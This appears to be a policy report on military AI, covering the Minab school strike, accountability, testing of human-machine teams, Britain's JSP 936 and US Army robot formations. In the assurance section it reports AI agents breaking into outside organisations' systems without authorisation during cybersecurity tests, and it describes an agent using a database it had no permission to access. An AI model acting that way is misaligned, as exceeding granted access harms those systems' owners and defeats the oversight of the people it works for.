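The most serious claim about the software is less certain, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation and what is known of it comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If so, the staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance, a typical form of automation bias. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets.

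Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Its statement and the officials' account could both be true if Maven did everything its specification required but its users believed it did more. In that case, the important question is who told users what the software would check, which may have been trainers or procurement officials as much as Palantir.

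After the strike became public, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. The company could evidently build such a check within months, but that doesn't show that anyone had asked for it before the war or that it would have caught this error. A tool that searched only the main target database would have missed the analyst's 2019 note, which was in a separate system.

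The New Indian Express stresses that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The reporting also does not show whether Maven moved the school up the priority list, how long anyone examined the target, or whether a slower process without AI would have used the same outdated record. Earlier reports quoted former officials who blamed people rather than AI. Later accounts suggest that contrast is too simple, because a human error in the database and misplaced reliance on the software could both have contributed.

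Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*, published in March, makes legal allegations that depend on what the attackers knew. If US forces failed to recognise the school, their planning was grossly negligent and the attack seriously violated humanitarian law. If they knew the school was there and still took too few precautions, they recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack, which states must investigate as a war crime.

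The officials' account fits the first possibility better. That possibility would make the United States responsible as a state but would leave prosecutors with a difficult case against any individual. The UN mission went further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike on Lamerd that killed 22 people. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, where prosecutors would have to show what particular people knew. The mission's report is not binding, though courts might later use its evidence.

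The Pentagon says its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with reports that Claude generated and ranked targets through Maven, if people made the final choices. But an officer who picks from a list has less influence than one who compiles it, especially when the list is long and there is little time to decide.

On 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, the former official Steven Feldstein, and Joe Chapa, a researcher in applied ethics. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that can hold hearings but cannot pass legislation.

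Nobody on the list represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing could expose weaknesses in the idea of human approval but was not set up to establish what happened at Minab. That would require Central Command's records and testimony from the people who handled the target.

### Why tracing responsibility is harder than asserting it

The policy reviews more often insist that people must remain responsible than explain how to trace or enforce that responsibility. Of the three broad surveys, only Krause discusses accountability for harm at length. Krause asks whether a state or an individual is responsible, but even with a clear answer, an investigator would not know which of the five people in the clinic strike had seen the test report.

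Tracing responsibility requires a record of who accepted each known fault, what the operator saw and how long the review took. An armed force could also name the people responsible in advance. For the clinic strike, that would have meant appointing one official to accept or reject the risk from old records and to inform every commander who used the software. The commander would then have had to sign for the time allowed per target. Such a rule would make it much harder for each of the five to say that someone else had dealt with the problem, though it would not make them all equally guilty.

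Enforcement is weaker still. The Pentagon is investigating its own forces' actions at Minab and has not published the findings. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could normally act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case. The United States could veto a referral. American law bars most claims for damage caused by US forces in combat, and the contractor defence protects many suppliers. Amnesty has called for a public report, prosecutions where the evidence supports them, and compensation for the families. The US government could publish the report and pay compensation without a new law on AI.

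## How can a human-machine team be tested and assured?

Testers can only show that a human-machine team is dependable at a narrow task, in conditions like those they have tried. Testing whether it is dependable in general would take far more people and time than any armed force has, and a software update can make the results obsolete. Someone therefore has to decide how much untested risk to accept.

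### Claims, evidence and arguments

Assurance starts with a claim about how a system will perform in a particular use. Suppose an army wants soldiers to supervise self-driving supply robots. It might claim that a robot will hit a person on fewer than one trip in 1,000 when it drives on tracks, in daylight and with a working radio link, and its operator has two weeks' training and supervises no other robot. Testers gather evidence, mostly from trials, and someone then has to argue that it supports the claim, for instance by explaining why results from a training ground should predict results near a front line. After each change to the software, the training or the task, the army has to check whether the argument still holds and test again where it doesn't.

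Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, are most concerned about the argument that links test results to claims about a system. An army can have a clear claim and many test results and still have little reason to expect the system to behave the same way in service. They also distinguish testing, which produces data, and evaluation, which judges the data against criteria, from the decision to field a system. An outside authority usually makes that decision and also weighs need, cost and schedule. In an emergency, it may be right to field a system with known gaps in its evidence, but those gaps remain.

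There is no agreement on how good the argument in an assurance case must be. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with specialists in civilian machinery, who had trouble finding objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict. Similarly, the Brookings commentary finds that there is no standard for how much testing of human-machine teams is enough, or what kind is needed.

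### Why test the person as well as the machine?

The claim about the supply robot covers both the robot and its operator, so testing the robot alone cannot establish it. Brookings warns that test results for each member do not carry over to the team, because people and machines may behave differently once they interact.

A session at the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul discussed how to test human-machine teams. According to an account of the session, *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), a system that is 90 per cent reliable may produce a better team than one that is 95 per cent reliable if people find its errors easier to correct.

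A more accurate system does not always make a more accurate team, as an example with invented rates shows. System A is right 95 times in 100, but its display hides its mistakes and the operator corrects only one of the five, so the team is right 96 per cent of the time. System B is right 90 times in 100 and its operator corrects eight of the ten mistakes, so that team is right 98 per cent of the time. But if System B's operator also overrules 3 per cent of its correct answers, the team's accuracy falls to 95.3 per cent, below that of System A's team.

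Helmer and colleagues say that testers often ignore this second kind of human error. They add that many designs rely on a person to fix the machine's mistakes, but that testers generally do not check effectively whether people do so.

Tests should therefore cover the display and the training, and they should also include an active opponent. An enemy who learns that the robots stop for any object on the track can halt a convoy with cardboard boxes. Unlike the weather, an enemy looks for a system's weak points, so a failure rate measured without an opponent may be far too low.

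*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes treating the person and the AI as one system and measuring how they interact as well as what they achieve. For the supply robots, testers would record any collisions, how soon operators noticed an alert, and how often they intervened needlessly. These records would help explain why the team did well or badly.

Specialists and officials do not yet agree that human-centred testing involves measuring human performance with AI systems. In an informal poll at the Seoul session, more participants rejected this idea than accepted it. Only about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, so the poll reflects the policy community's views more than those of testers.

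### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the chance of a collision on each trip is *p* and the trips are independent. The chance of completing *n* trips without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no collisions can work out the highest value of *p* that would still give such a clean run a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Thirty trips without a failure rule out only rates above about 10 per cent, and 300 rule out rates above 1 per cent. It takes about 3,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

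The army will also want to know whether the claim holds for new operators, experienced ones and reservists, and whether it holds at night, in smoke and under jamming as well as in clear daylight.

| What the testers want to show | Clean trips needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 collision in 1,000 trips, for one group of operators in one condition | 3,000 |
| The same for each of three groups of operators | 9,000 |
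| The same for each group in each of four conditions | 36,000 |
| All of it again after a software update | 72,000 in total |

If each trip takes 20 minutes, ten operators working eight hours a day would need 150 days for the 36,000 trips, and another 150 after the update. The standard of one collision in 1,000 trips is not especially strict, since it would mean about 31 collisions a month at the pace of Ukraine's ground-robot missions in October 2026.

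Even a good robot could fail this test by bad luck. If its true collision rate were 1 in 2,000 trips, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trips without a collision. After one collision, the testers would need about 4,700 trips in total to support the same claim.

A tester could instead spread 3,000 clean trips across all 12 combinations of operators and conditions. The overall rate would then be below 1 in 1,000 for that mix of trips, but each combination would get only 250 trips, which gives a bound of 1.2 per cent. A weakness that appears only in smoke could therefore go unnoticed.

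#### Thirty people are not 3,000 people

Trips by the same operator are not independent, because a person brings the same habits to each one. Suppose 30 operators make 100 clean trips each, and none of them has the dangerous habit of dismissing alerts unread. By the same formula, nearly one in ten of all operators could still have that habit. More trips by the same 30 people would not lower that figure.

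Helmer and colleagues expect most tests to have tens of participants at best. Developers cannot run soldiers through huge numbers of cases automatically, as they can with software. A simulated operator would be cheaper, but Helmer and colleagues say nobody can yet build a validated one.

#### A shortcut and its price

Testers can reduce the number of trials by testing the robot and the operator separately. A collision requires the robot to miss a person and the operator to fail to step in. If the robot misses fewer than 1 person in 100, and the operator fails to correct fewer than 1 in 10 of those misses, the team will hit fewer than 1 person in 1,000. About 300 runs without a miss would support the first figure, and about 30 planted errors, all caught by the operator, would support the second. The total is about 330 trials instead of 3,000, though confidence in the combined result could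 be as low as 90 per cent.

The argument now relies on two assumptions in place of some of the evidence from trials. The first is that the planted errors resemble the robot's real ones, including failures to detect people whom darkness hides from both the camera and the operator. The second is that operators stay as alert when errors are rare as they were in a test full of them, and research on automation bias suggests that they won't. The shortcut is still worth using, provided the file states these assumptions and someone later checks them against records from real missions.

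### When the system changes after the test

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rely on eight assumptions, which fall into four groups. Testers assume that they can describe the limits of what a system may do, that the system will stay the same, that its parts will behave the same together as they did separately, and that people can supervise it. AI agents weaken all eight assumptions.

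An agent selects which sources to use and may retain information from earlier work, so it can behave differently from the version that passed the test even if nobody has installed an update. It also uses each output as the input to its next step, so a small early mistake may affect every later step. Testers who check only the final recommendation would not notice if the agent had reached a correct answer by using a database it had no permission to access.

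Testing and assuring human-machine teams is a practical problem for the Pentagon, which launched a programme called Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it announced the programme, but Richard and colleagues doubt that current methods can support broad promises about such systems.

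In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their general-purpose AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. Richard and colleagues consider these failures a symptom of testing that is still largely ad hoc. An agent in a military headquarters would have the weaknesses of the model it is built on.

One proposed remedy is to make narrower assurance claims that expire. For example, an army could let an AI agent rank supply requests for one division for 90 days, use separate software to block it from sending orders, and measure how much its rankings vary when it repeats the same task. A named officer would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and the permission would lapse early if the agent gained a new tool. This is more realistic than a certificate that lasts for the life of the system, but it requires the army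 to keep testers available after the system enters service.

Richard and colleagues do not assess methods for showing that people can supervise an agent, because these require experiments with people, which their review did not cover. They add that an operator cannot learn how far to rely on an agent until testers have established how it normally behaves.

### Britain's rules: JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence has published detailed rules for military AI in a directive called *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. The directive covers systems from target-recognition software to language models used in personnel work, but excludes search engines and low-risk office tools. It distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do. If a project cannot meet a requirement, staff may tailor the rules after assessing the extra risk.

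#### Who decides?

Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have proper assurance. When a system passes from developers to users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Every year, each organisation's board must send one of the ministry's most senior civil servants a statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

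Project staff rate each use of AI by how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating, from minor to critical, determines who has to approve the project. The organisation itself can approve minor and moderate risks, while major ones go to a body that oversees all of defence. Critical ones go to the senior civil servant who receives the annual statements or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. AI used in weapons gets special attention.

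A weakness of this system is that the level of approval depends on the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. If the main safeguard is an operator who checks the machine's output, a project could get a low risk rating before anyone has tested whether operators catch the machine's errors. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that they do before accepting the rating.

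#### What evidence do the rules require?

The table applies some of the compulsory requirements to the supply robots.

| Requirement in JSP 936 | What it could mean for the robots |
|---|---|
| Define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work | Tracks, daylight and a working radio link |
| Test across those conditions, at their edges and beyond them | Run trips at dusk, and show that the robot stops safely in smoke |
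| Keep data for independent checks separate from training data | Use video of tracks that the developers have never seen |
| Involve users in testing, including after retraining | Soldiers from the receiving unit repeat some trips after an update |
| Test old and new behaviour after an update | Check that better detection of animals has not worsened detection of people |
| Monitor performance in use | Log near misses and interventions by the operator |

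A model must also come with information about its known errors and weaknesses. In the invented clinic strike, a rule like this would have made the commander more likely to learn that one in eight of the old records was wrong. If a system causes severe harm or behaves outside acceptable limits, the ministry must stop using it until the ministry can manage the risk.

The directive requires confidence "commensurate" with the risk but does not set a number for how much testing is enough. The people responsible for the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate. A single number would make little sense for both a personnel database and an armed drone, but without one, two honest officers could review the same 300 incident-free trips and reach opposite decisions.

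Under JSP 936, when AI replaces a person or an older system, its developers may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. The supply robots would then have to be at least as safe as soldiers driving the same route. This gives testers a clearer target, provided the army knows how often its drivers hit people.

When a team's human and machine members learn from each other, the ministry must obtain assurance for that team individually. This is sensible but expensive. If 50 crews each train with their own adaptive robot, the army has 50 different teams to assess.

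### How ready is the British ministry?

The ministry called its directive an "aiming point" in November 2024, because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A year later, MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarised the first statements by the responsible officers and described the work as being at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations had appointed such an officer, and more than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

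All of the statements identified a shortage of qualified and experienced staff as the main difficulty. Some officers had drawn on experts who were also doing other jobs. The ministry had not finished turning general policy into instructions for particular uses, and some organisations wanted more consistent contract terms.

The summary is otherwise positive and says that governance matches the level of AI activity, but this is the ministry's judgement of itself. It does not give the number of systems that officers had tested, delayed or refused, so a reader cannot tell whether the rules have stopped any system. The responsible officers' job is to see that other people assure individual systems, rather than to do it themselves. This is hard when there are too few people to do the work.

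An outside study, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), gave a less favourable account, drawing on interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in defence testing generally but called AI assurance in defence "nascent" and "not mature". National security agencies were further ahead, partly because they had adopted AI earlier and developed their own experts. One interviewee said that people in defence see assurance as stopping to think about a problem while others rush to deliver.

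Several interviewees considered outside companies critical because the ministry lacks the staff to do all the work itself. But buyers have no certification scheme to help them identify competent ones. The companies are often not told the intended use or given the data, because much of this information is secret, and short contracts give them little reason to invest. Interviewees also compared a developer testing its own product to someone marking their own homework.

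One interviewee proposed that the government set the criteria, suppliers test against them, and the government then check the results itself or hire someone independent to do so. This would make good use of scarce staff if the final check included new trials, but it would add little if officials only reread the supplier's report.

The study is based on 15 interviews across defence, national security and policing, so only some concern the armed forces. One of its aims was to help the assurance industry grow, and it had support from a centre that studies Britain's economic competitiveness. Its findings on staff shortages are nevertheless credible because the ministry reported the same problem.

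Money is part of the difficulty. According to the May 2024 minutes of the ministry's ethics panel (MOD, 2024), "Responsible AI is not free" and budgets need to cover training and technical assurance. Karner and colleagues report that much of the funding for autonomy in British defence will not arrive until 2027.

A system that passed its tests could fail six months later as conditions change. JSP 936 requires the ministry to monitor AI "at an appropriate rate", but according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, this requirement does not yet translate into concrete contract terms. For the supply robots, a contract might require the supplier to investigate every near miss within a week and pay for retesting after each update.

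The ministry's Defence AI Centre has issued a practitioners' handbook that covers an AI system's life cycle, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But in a June 2026 paper, Cockburn and Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI. According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Cockburn and Farrow regard the directive as a foundation that needs better methods, guidance and organisation.

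### The United States: faster fielding, fewer testers

American specialists have proposed a process much like the British one. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, organises evidence around explicit claims and divides the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance. The process is meant to be both fast and rigorous, but it is not binding.

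The main official changes of 2025 and 2026 favoured speed. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. The office oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports on them to Congress. The cut left fewer people to question the results, but it did not halve testing, because the office's central staff does not run most of the trials.

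According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release, but leaves the method to future guidance. The Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory testing rules, but not the law that requires operational testing before a major weapons programme enters full production. That law is better suited to aircraft than to language models, which their suppliers replace every few months.

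The June 2026 presidential memorandum repeated the one-month deadline while making assurance one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon has cleared more companies to supply AI for its most secret networks without a matching increase in evaluation facilities, staff or lawyers. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status by mid-August.

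The British directive requires new tests after an update but sets no deadline, while the American strategy sets a deadline and leaves the instructions for later. Practice may differ from these written rules. Britain's shortage of staff may make its tests less thorough than the directive suggests, and American units may test more than the strategy requires.

### Should armed forces wait for better evidence?

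Delaying a system can lead to deaths. In the earlier bomb-detection example, for every 100 bombs on the route during a delay, a soldier working alone would miss 18 that they would have found with the better model. The British ministry warns that poor assurance can lead it to use a system too late as well as too soon. Richard and colleagues point out that some evidence can only come from using a system, so an army that waited for all the evidence would never field one.

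Bureaucracy can cause delay without adding evidence or protecting anyone, for example when a form requires the same test result three times. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the Pentagon's haste, but they think many of the barriers it removed were long overdue for removal.

The argument for speed depends on the new team being better, which is what the tests are supposed to establish. In the bomb example, if soldiers come to rely on the detector and search less carefully, nearly all of the gain disappears and the army gets almost nothing from hurrying. It could not know whether this would happen until it had tested soldiers and the detector together.

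Kane and Chaudhry, like Krause, worry that haste can be self-defeating. If nobody has identified how a model fails, operators may learn to distrust it and work around it.

Thirty days is also very little time for trials with people. To finish the 36,000 robot trips in a month, the army would need 50 operators instead of ten, and it might have to start again when the next model arrived. A sensible force would test less where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. It could give a new model to a few supply planners within days, compare their plans with those made the old way, and withdraw the model if their plans were worse. For software that recommends targets, it should keep the old version in service until the new one has passed trials with the officers who will use it.

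## What must change in training, units and alliances?

If the US Army's experience is typical, soldiers can learn to operate a robot within two weeks. It is harder to teach them when to overrule it, to maintain that skill, and to prepare a unit for losing the robot or the only soldier who can run it. When allies work together, a soldier who knows one country's machines may know nothing about another's.

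### What operators have to learn

Rickli and colleagues want soldiers of every rank to understand what their machines do and where those machines fail. They quote J. Johnson, who expects soldiers to judge in real time whether a prediction is reliable, whether acting on it would be ethical, and whether the system needs recalibrating. Few riflemen could do all of that under fire, but an operator can learn one machine's main limits and the signs that it is about to fail.

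The Army's experimental robot platoon shows what those limits might be. According to Young and Winstead, its ground robots could not go far from their operators unless a drone relayed the signal. Their batteries had to be managed carefully, and the platoon's radios, drones and robots could jam one another. An operator who knows this can warn a commander that a robot will lose contact behind the next ridge, and ask for a relay drone before sending it there.

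Language models fail in less visible ways. Nurkin and Siegel describe war games in which a US Marine Corps school explored how such models could help officers plan. The organisers concluded that people still had to spot false claims. They warned that untrained users risked confirmation bias, the tendency to accept a claim because it fits what one already believes. A list of known faults is less useful here because a model can produce a different false claim each time, so planners need a habit such as checking every fact the plan depends on against a second source.

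Operators also need to know whose orders take priority. Nurkin and Siegel point out that several people may give the same machine contradictory instructions. If a company commander tells a robot to wait and a platoon leader tells it to advance, both need to know beforehand which order it will follow.

### Classroom teaching and practice with the machine

The experimental platoon learned mostly by doing. Its soldiers first handled the equipment with help from manufacturers' technicians and Army trainers. Young and Winstead report that the soldiers were proficient with all of it in a week and had mastered it, including troubleshooting, in about two. They then practised timing in tactical exercises without troops, and finally fought mock battles against an opponent free to choose any tactics.

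In February 2026 the Army began a three-week course for leaders at Fort Benning, the renamed Georgia post where the platoon trained. The course is for officers from first lieutenant to major and for senior sergeants (Murnin, 2026, *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*). Students discuss ground robots, small drones, the radio spectrum, the effects of terrain and weather, and ethics. In planning exercises, they command a company that has robots attached, while the instructor plays an enemy who adapts to their plans.

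Classroom teaching can cover machines that the Army does not yet own. It also avoids the need for land, airspace and several radio frequencies, which Young and Winstead say a robot platoon requires to train. But an instructor can only introduce failures that people already know about. The riflemen who kept firing before the robots had made contact revealed a problem that a planning exercise could easily miss, because in a written plan the riflemen hold their fire.

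Comparing the course with the platoon can't settle which method works better, because they taught different jobs to different people. The closest evidence is the laboratory review by Berger and colleagues, which tentatively favours practice with quick feedback. In a direct trial, two groups of operators would train for equal hours, one in class and one on the machine. Researchers would then count how many planted errors each group caught at the end of training and again three months later.

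Simulators offer a compromise. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers ran a mixed force of robotic vehicles and aircraft for two weeks against a human-controlled opponent. They adapted quickly, and their reported workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and operators who feel comfortable may still miss things.

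Two retired Army leaders cited in the same article, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, want brigades to train with large numbers of robots at their home bases before going to the national training centres. A unit that first uses its robots at a major exercise will probably spend much of the exercise learning the controls.

### Skill fade and dependence

Skill fade is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It can affect both an operator's ability to run the machine and a unit's ability to do the job without it. The platoon's two-week figure measures how fast soldiers learned, not what they would remember after six months on other duties.

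Ropelewski warns in the Modern War Institute's journal that leaders who depend on machines may lose initiative. This matters because American doctrine relies on "mission command", under which junior leaders act on their commander's intent when orders are late or incomplete. The article does not measure the effect.

Rickli and colleagues recommend training personnel to work both with and without their machines. Training without the machines leaves less time to train with them. For example, a staff that holds 20 planning exercises a year and runs five without its software loses a quarter of its practice with the software.

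Some jobs also cannot be done the old way. Nobody can watch 80 drones unaided, so a unit preparing to work without its control software has to practise a smaller job, such as watching the four or five feeds that matter most. An infantry company preparing to work without robots has to practise sending soldiers forward first, which the robots are meant to prevent. Commanders may be reluctant to spend training time on a method they hope never to use again.

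### Losing the robot or its operator

Rickli and colleagues ask whether a unit would still function if it lost its machine or a soldier whose skills nobody else had. They think a unit built around a machine is very unlikely to be able to carry on without it. They propose wider training and backup systems.

To see how much each remedy helps, suppose that in a month of fighting each soldier has a one in five chance of becoming a casualty and each robot has the same chance of being destroyed.

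| Preparation | Chance of having a working robot and someone to run it after a month |
|---|---|
| One trained soldier, one robot | 64% |
| Two trained soldiers, one robot | 77% |
| One trained soldier, two robots | 77% |
| Two trained soldiers, two robots | 92% |

A second trained soldier and a spare robot help equally here, but the soldier needs about two weeks of training and regular refreshers, while the robot needs money, transport and batteries. A spare may be the better choice for a cheap supply robot, but the Army would probably do better to train a second soldier for an expensive armed vehicle.

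The figures assume that losses are independent, but often they won't be. Young and Winstead write that the platoon's whole air section, five people with their equipment, fits into one vehicle. A single hit on that vehicle could remove the operators and everyone able to replace them. Jamming or a software fault could disable both robots at once. A backup that works differently, such as a robot on a fibre-optic line, gives better protection but adds another system for soldiers to learn.

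Greater autonomy makes the loss of an operator more serious. The platoon used nine soldiers for five ground robots. Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025) reports that Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who ran the Army office developing the next version, wanted one operator to control four robots. That would require far fewer soldiers, but one casualty could then idle four robots.

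An artillery experiment in California concentrated control in a similar way. A small crew in one vehicle directed a robotic rocket launcher and a robotic resupply vehicle, according to EIN Presswire's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence*. The crew could stay kilometres from the launcher, but an enemy who found the crew's vehicle could put both machines out of action with one strike.

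### Why heavy losses favour short courses

Rickli and colleagues cite an analyst who thinks each of an army's scarce soldiers will deserve "fighter-pilot-level investment in training". They doubt that an army could sustain such training in a war like Ukraine's, where it must keep replacing the people it loses.

Replacing lost operators gets harder as the training course gets longer. Suppose a brigade has 100 operators and loses ten a month. To replace them, it needs five people in training at any time if the course takes two weeks, and 60 if it takes six months. If losses then double to 20 a month, the brigade with the six-month course will be 60 operators short by the time the first additional trainees arrive. With the two-week course, it would be five short.

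Rickli and colleagues therefore expect human-machine teams to make up a smaller share of an army as a long war continues. The rapid growth in Ukraine's ground-robot missions does not fit that pattern so far, but soldiers drive most of those robots by remote control. Ukraine has shown that an army can keep finding drivers despite heavy losses, but finding drivers is easier than producing operators who can judge a machine's decisions.

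Autonomy could shorten training in steering and controls, but it would also make operators' judgement more important. An army in a hurry may cut training in judgement because poor judgement is harder to notice than poor driving. An operator who can't drive a robot fails on the first day, while one who trusts it in the wrong conditions may do well for weeks.

### The US Army's integrated formations

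The US Army has tried to turn these ideas into regular units called human-machine integrated formations. In Army Times' *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023), General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, explained the aim with the example of a river crossing, saying the Army should not find out where the enemy is by putting soldiers on the assault bridge. He also said the Army would never hand ethical decisions to a robot.

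Early exercises gave some support to the plan. Young and Winstead report that the platoon's air section destroyed whole enemy platoons and armoured vehicles before any soldier fired a shot, and that the ground robots drew fire away from soldiers. These were mock battles, described in the Army's own infantry journal. The article shows that robots can make first contact, but it does not compare the platoon's casualties with those of an ordinary platoon on the same mission, so we cannot tell from it how many lives that would save.

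In a 2025 study for Army Futures Command, RAND examined the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI and recommended ways to ensure that the Army builds systems that fit the soldiers who must use them. RAND notes that in the best small units, a soldier can recognise a comrade's silhouette and gait in the dark, and that the best staffs absorb their commander's style over time. When a unit loses an operator, a short course can teach a replacement the technical skills much faster than the unit can rebuild that familiarity.

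The Washington Times (2025) reported in March that the US Army planned to field its first integrated platoons by 2027. Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* gave the target as fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027) and said there would be infantry and armoured versions. By August 2025, the Army intended to return two platoons' worth of upgraded robots to soldiers between October and December 2026, in time for an exercise at the National Training Center in California.

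The programme's future then became uncertain. In December 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that the service's acquisition chief would decide during 2026 which parts were still useful, according to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025). The pending decision put at risk a contract that the Army had awarded that autumn. Under it, AeroVironment was to supply a single interface for planning missions and managing the robots' autonomy and payloads, according to the company's announcement, *AV Awarded U.S. Army RCCTO Contract for Kinesis*.

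The Army has since announced broader plans. On 1 October 2026 its acting secretary ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which will bring autonomous equipment into aviation, armour, artillery, supply, engineer and training units. Two weeks later, Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) reported on further units for experiments. Military Times surveyed the Army's work that month without mentioning the integrated formations by name, and public sources do not make clear whether the two platoons will receive their robots as planned. The 2027 deadline has not passed, and the Army clearly still aims to send machines first.

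Miller remains optimistic about the technology. In October he said that if a commercial delivery robot can find its way from one place to another, "surely your Army can figure this out". The comparison is more useful for supply runs behind the lines than for those near the front, where an enemy is trying to stop them.

### Procurement and resistance to change

Nurkin and Siegel blame slow adoption on the cautious officials of the "frozen middle" and on a purchasing system designed for large weapons. The Pentagon sets requirements and budgets separately for hundreds of programmes, so it struggles to buy software and cheap robots that change every few months. Nurkin and Siegel also complain that some staff protect their own institution's interests.

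The integrated formations only partly fit this account. The Army was slow to drop its own software for driving ground robots, which it had spent years developing, and did so more than a year after reports that companies had doubts. But within about a year it also declined to sign a contract for a robotic combat vehicle, changed its plans for uncrewed scout vehicles, and reopened the question of the formations' future. Miller defended "exercising our authority to stop things that don't make sense anymore", even new ones.

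Cancelling a poor programme quickly is better than finishing it, but budget decisions can take away a unit's robots, and every change of equipment requires new training. Faster buying will therefore produce usable teams only if the Army gives units enough time with one system to learn its weaknesses.

The U.S. Army now buys autonomous systems by mission. In July 2026 it chose four companies to build prototypes that clear minefields and obstacles. In August it chose six more vendors for robots that carry supplies, evacuate casualties and extend radio networks (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). The approach makes sense because, as Miller observed, some companies are good at off-road driving and others at on-road driving.

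It also increases the number of systems that soldiers must learn. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) therefore calls for equipment that is easy to train on and for common controls across different machines. Common controls could let a soldier take over an unfamiliar robot if its operator was hurt. But two robots with the same controls may fail in different ways, and the soldier may wrongly expect the new one to behave like the old one.

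Congress normally assigns money to specific budget lines, which makes it hard to move funds from one kind of drone to another. For 2026, it let the Army merge 13 lines for drones, counter-drone equipment and electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Army C2 to see more budget line consolidation in FY27* (2026). The Army can now respond faster to a new threat, though Congress may find it harder to see what each system costs.

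Some resistance has practical causes that new purchasing rules won't remove. Young and Winstead write that leaders at all levels must "buy in", and that battalion commanders must choose the right people for the robot platoon. Unless the Army adds soldiers, a commander who forms an 18-person platoon must take 18 people from other work, probably including some of the best.

### Working with allies

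Interoperability is difficult even within one army. In 2026 the US Army asked defence companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems so that the machines could communicate (Ceder, 2026, *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*). Allies have the same technical problem, along with separate secrets, budgets and laws.

Suppose an American robot's software labels a truck a rocket launcher and sends its location to an allied artillery battery. The ally's rules require an officer to look at the original video before firing, but the video is on a classified American network that the officer cannot use. The officer must either fire without being able to check the label or wait and risk letting a real launcher escape.

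Sharing the video would solve only part of the problem. The American operator may have learned over months that the software often mistakes long trucks for launchers, but the allied officer has no such experience. Rickli and colleagues expect technical parts of a team to transfer between forces more easily than trust, which people build over time with a particular system. They add that an interface or communication style that works well in one language or culture may not suit another. A simple remedy here would be a voice link, so the American operator could warn the officer about the trucks.

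Rickli and colleagues warn of a divide between countries with advanced human-machine teams and those without. If a well-equipped force finds and attacks targets within seconds, an ally outside its network may be unable to contribute. That could also worsen political arguments over who carries an alliance's burden.

Allied forces that buy the same software can still end up using different versions of it because their national rules differ. Britain requires new tests after an AI system changes, while the Pentagon wants the newest models within 30 days of release. A British headquarters could therefore be using an older model than the American headquarters next to it, and the two could receive different advice from the same data without either staff knowing why.

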